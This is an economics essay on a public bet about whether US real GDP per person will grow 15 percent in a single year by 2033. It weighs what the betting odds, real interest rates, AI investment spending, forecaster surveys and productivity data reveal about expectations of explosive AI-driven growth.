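Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* describes a bet made in August 2026 on whether US real GDP per person will grow by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 that it will, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. The economist Benjamin Moll staked $40,000 against it, and Andrew Ho staked $200,000.

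The bet measures growth from the previous peak, so a recovery from a crash doesn't count. If output fell by 20 percent and then rose by 25 percent, it would only be back where it started.

Whether the condition is met depends on how quickly growth rises as well as how high it goes. If growth in output per person rose in a straight line from 2 to 30 percent, starting in January 2027, the fast-growth side would win if the rise took about 15 years or less. It would lose if the rise took 20 years, even though growth would be almost 12 percent by the deadline and still rising. It would also lose if output per person grew by 10 percent a year for five years, which would make Americans 61 percent richer. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, it would win in 2029.

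The stakes are $60,000 against $240,000, so both sides would break even on average if the probability were 20 percent. Assuming each side expects to profit, the bet shows only that three people think the probability is higher than that and two think it is lower.

Even that inference assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the bettors whoever wins. After a year of 15 percent growth, the winners might already be much richer, or money might buy less of what they care about. If both sides value a dollar half as much in that case, the fast-growth side should take the bet only if it thinks the probability of such growth is above one third, and the other side should take it if it thinks the probability is below one third. The same odds therefore imply a probability of 20 percent if a dollar is worth the same in both cases, and 33 percent if it is worth half as much after fast growth.

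The five also chose to take part, and some may have done so partly to draw attention to their views or to test an argument in public. Because outsiders can't bet against the odds in a private agreement, those odds don't get corrected when most people think they are wrong, as they would in a market with thousands of traders.

### Interest rates

Financial markets involve far more money, so economists have looked there for signs that investors expect explosive growth. The main candidate is the long-term real interest rate, which is the return on lending after inflation. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and firms that expect a boom want to borrow. Both push the rate up. In a standard model,

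$$r=\rho+\eta g$$

where *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is expected growth in consumption, and ρ and η stand for impatience and the preference for steady consumption, as in Korinek and Suh's model. If ρ is 1 percent and η is 1, growth of 2 percent gives a real rate of 3 percent, while growth of 30 percent gives a rate of 31.

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish applied this reasoning to AI in 2023. They argued that real rates should rise if investors expect an AI boom, and also if they expect human extinction, because people have little reason to save for a future they won't live to see. Because long-term real rates were low at the time, they concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI within about 30 years.

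The argument works well against near-certainty and poorly against moderate probabilities. Suppose a bond pays $100, adjusted for inflation, in 30 years. At a real rate of 3 percent it is worth about $41 today. If explosive growth is coming, investors will be so rich by then that they now value the payment at almost nothing. A 20 percent chance of explosive growth therefore takes about a fifth off the price, leaving it at $33, which corresponds to a rate of 3.7 percent. In general, a probability *p* of explosive growth can raise the rate on a bond lasting *T* years by no more than

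$$\frac{-\ln(1-p)}{T}$$

A 20 percent chance raises the 30-year rate by at most 0.7 percentage points, and a 50 percent chance raises it by 2.3. Government borrowing or a change in demand for safe assets could easily cause or hide a 0.7-point change, so we can't tell from long-term rates whether investors agree with MacAskill or Moll.

It is also uncertain whether expectations of rapid AI growth raise or lower interest rates. Workers who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more, which lowers rates even if output is about to rise sharply. Rates could also rise because companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, whether or not the investment pays off. An investor who is sure that markets are wrong might have to wait decades to profit, so mistaken prices can last.

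### Investment

Investment also reflects expectations, and Wachter and Wachter (2026) study it in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*. Companies build data centres before they know how much people will pay to use them, so their spending depends on the demand they expect.

Analysts cited in The Business Times' *Economists boost US growth forecasts for third quarter* say AI-related capital spending may exceed $1 trillion in 2026 and $1.5 trillion in 2027. But $1 trillion is only about 0.8 percent of world output, or one twenty-fifth of what the all-knowing planner in Epoch AI's GATE model would have invested in 2025.

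Spending on this scale could be profitable without growth accelerating much. If a quarter of the equipment's value wears out each year and investors want a 10 percent return, $1 trillion of equipment has to earn about $350 billion a year after running costs, or 0.3 percent of world output. An AI industry of that size would be very large by the standards of software, but it wouldn't need to replace most human work.

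A company may also invest because it fears losing customers to a rival, even if it doubts the industry as a whole will earn a good return. Low investment would be just as hard to interpret, since shortages of electricity or chips can keep spending below what investors want. Investment data can more easily rule out the view that companies consider AI a minor product than distinguish a large new industry from explosive growth.

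### Current growth and the data-centre boom

American growth is close to its recent average. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), 32 forecasters put annualised growth at 2.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026 and 2.3 percent in the fourth. They expected growth of 2.1 to 2.4 percent a year from 2026 to 2029. Chinn (2026) reports in *November Survey of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth* that forecasters in the November edition also expected continued growth and a low probability of a contraction.

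A few people expect faster growth in the near future. Elon Musk says AI could double American growth to 4 percent in 2027, while the Federal Reserve's median projection is 2.4 percent, according to The News International's *Elon Musk’s 2027 AI forecast* (2026). EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that the economist Gad Levanon expects growth of 3 to 4 percent a year through 2031 if there is no recession. Even those rates would be far below the bet's 15 percent.

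AI already contributes to growth, but much of the visible contribution comes from building it. Morningstar's *US Economic Outlook* (2026), a summary of the firm's quarterly report, estimates that AI investment added 0.4 percent to GDP growth in 2025, presumably meaning percentage points. That would be a fifth of the total in a year of 2 percent growth.

AI investment's contribution to GDP growth depends on how much that investment rises from year to year and how much of the equipment is imported. If American companies spend $100 billion more on data centres than the year before and import $60 billion of additional chips for them, GDP rises by $40 billion, or about 0.13 percent. If their spending stays at that level the following year, it adds nothing to growth, and if it falls, it reduces growth. This matters for 2027 because Morningstar expects AI spending to slow, while the analysts cited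 by The Business Times expect it to rise by about half.

Gains from using AI would appear elsewhere, such as in insurers handling more claims per employee or hospitals treating more patients with the same staff. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the best single measure of these gains, because output per hour also rises when workers get more equipment. Karger and colleagues put recent TFP growth at 0.97 percent a year and labour productivity growth at 1.94 percent, as of 2025. Jones and Tonetti put average TFP growth since 1950 at 1.2 percent, so TFP growth showed no sign of accelerating. AI assisted too few working hours for much acceleration to be expected yet.

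TFP is also a slow and noisy indicator. It is calculated as a remainder, so measurement errors could easily hide a gain of two or three tenths of a percentage point from AI. Several years of TFP growth well above 1 percent would be much better evidence than one good quarter.

### What current growth can rule out

Growth of 2 to 2.5 percent rules out accelerations that should already be visible. The table gives the growth rate three years into a hypothetical climb from 2 to 30 percent growth that began in late 2023. It covers a straight-line climb and one in which the extra growth rises with the square of elapsed time.

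| Length of the climb | Growth after three years, straight line | Growth after three years, late rise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10.4% | 4.5% |
| 20 years | 6.2% | 2.6% |
| 30 years | 4.8% | 2.3% |

*Continuous growth rates.*

The data rule out every straight-line climb in the table and the 10-year late-rising climb. They can't rule out the 20-year and 30-year late-rising climbs, because growth on those paths would still be within a few tenths of a percentage point of its present rate. On the 20-year path, growth wouldn't pass 5 percent until 2030.

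An acceleration that comes mostly after 2027, as in Korinek and colleagues' faster scenarios, is even harder to rule out. But current growth is evidence against forecasts that the boom would have started by now, such as GATE's default simulation.
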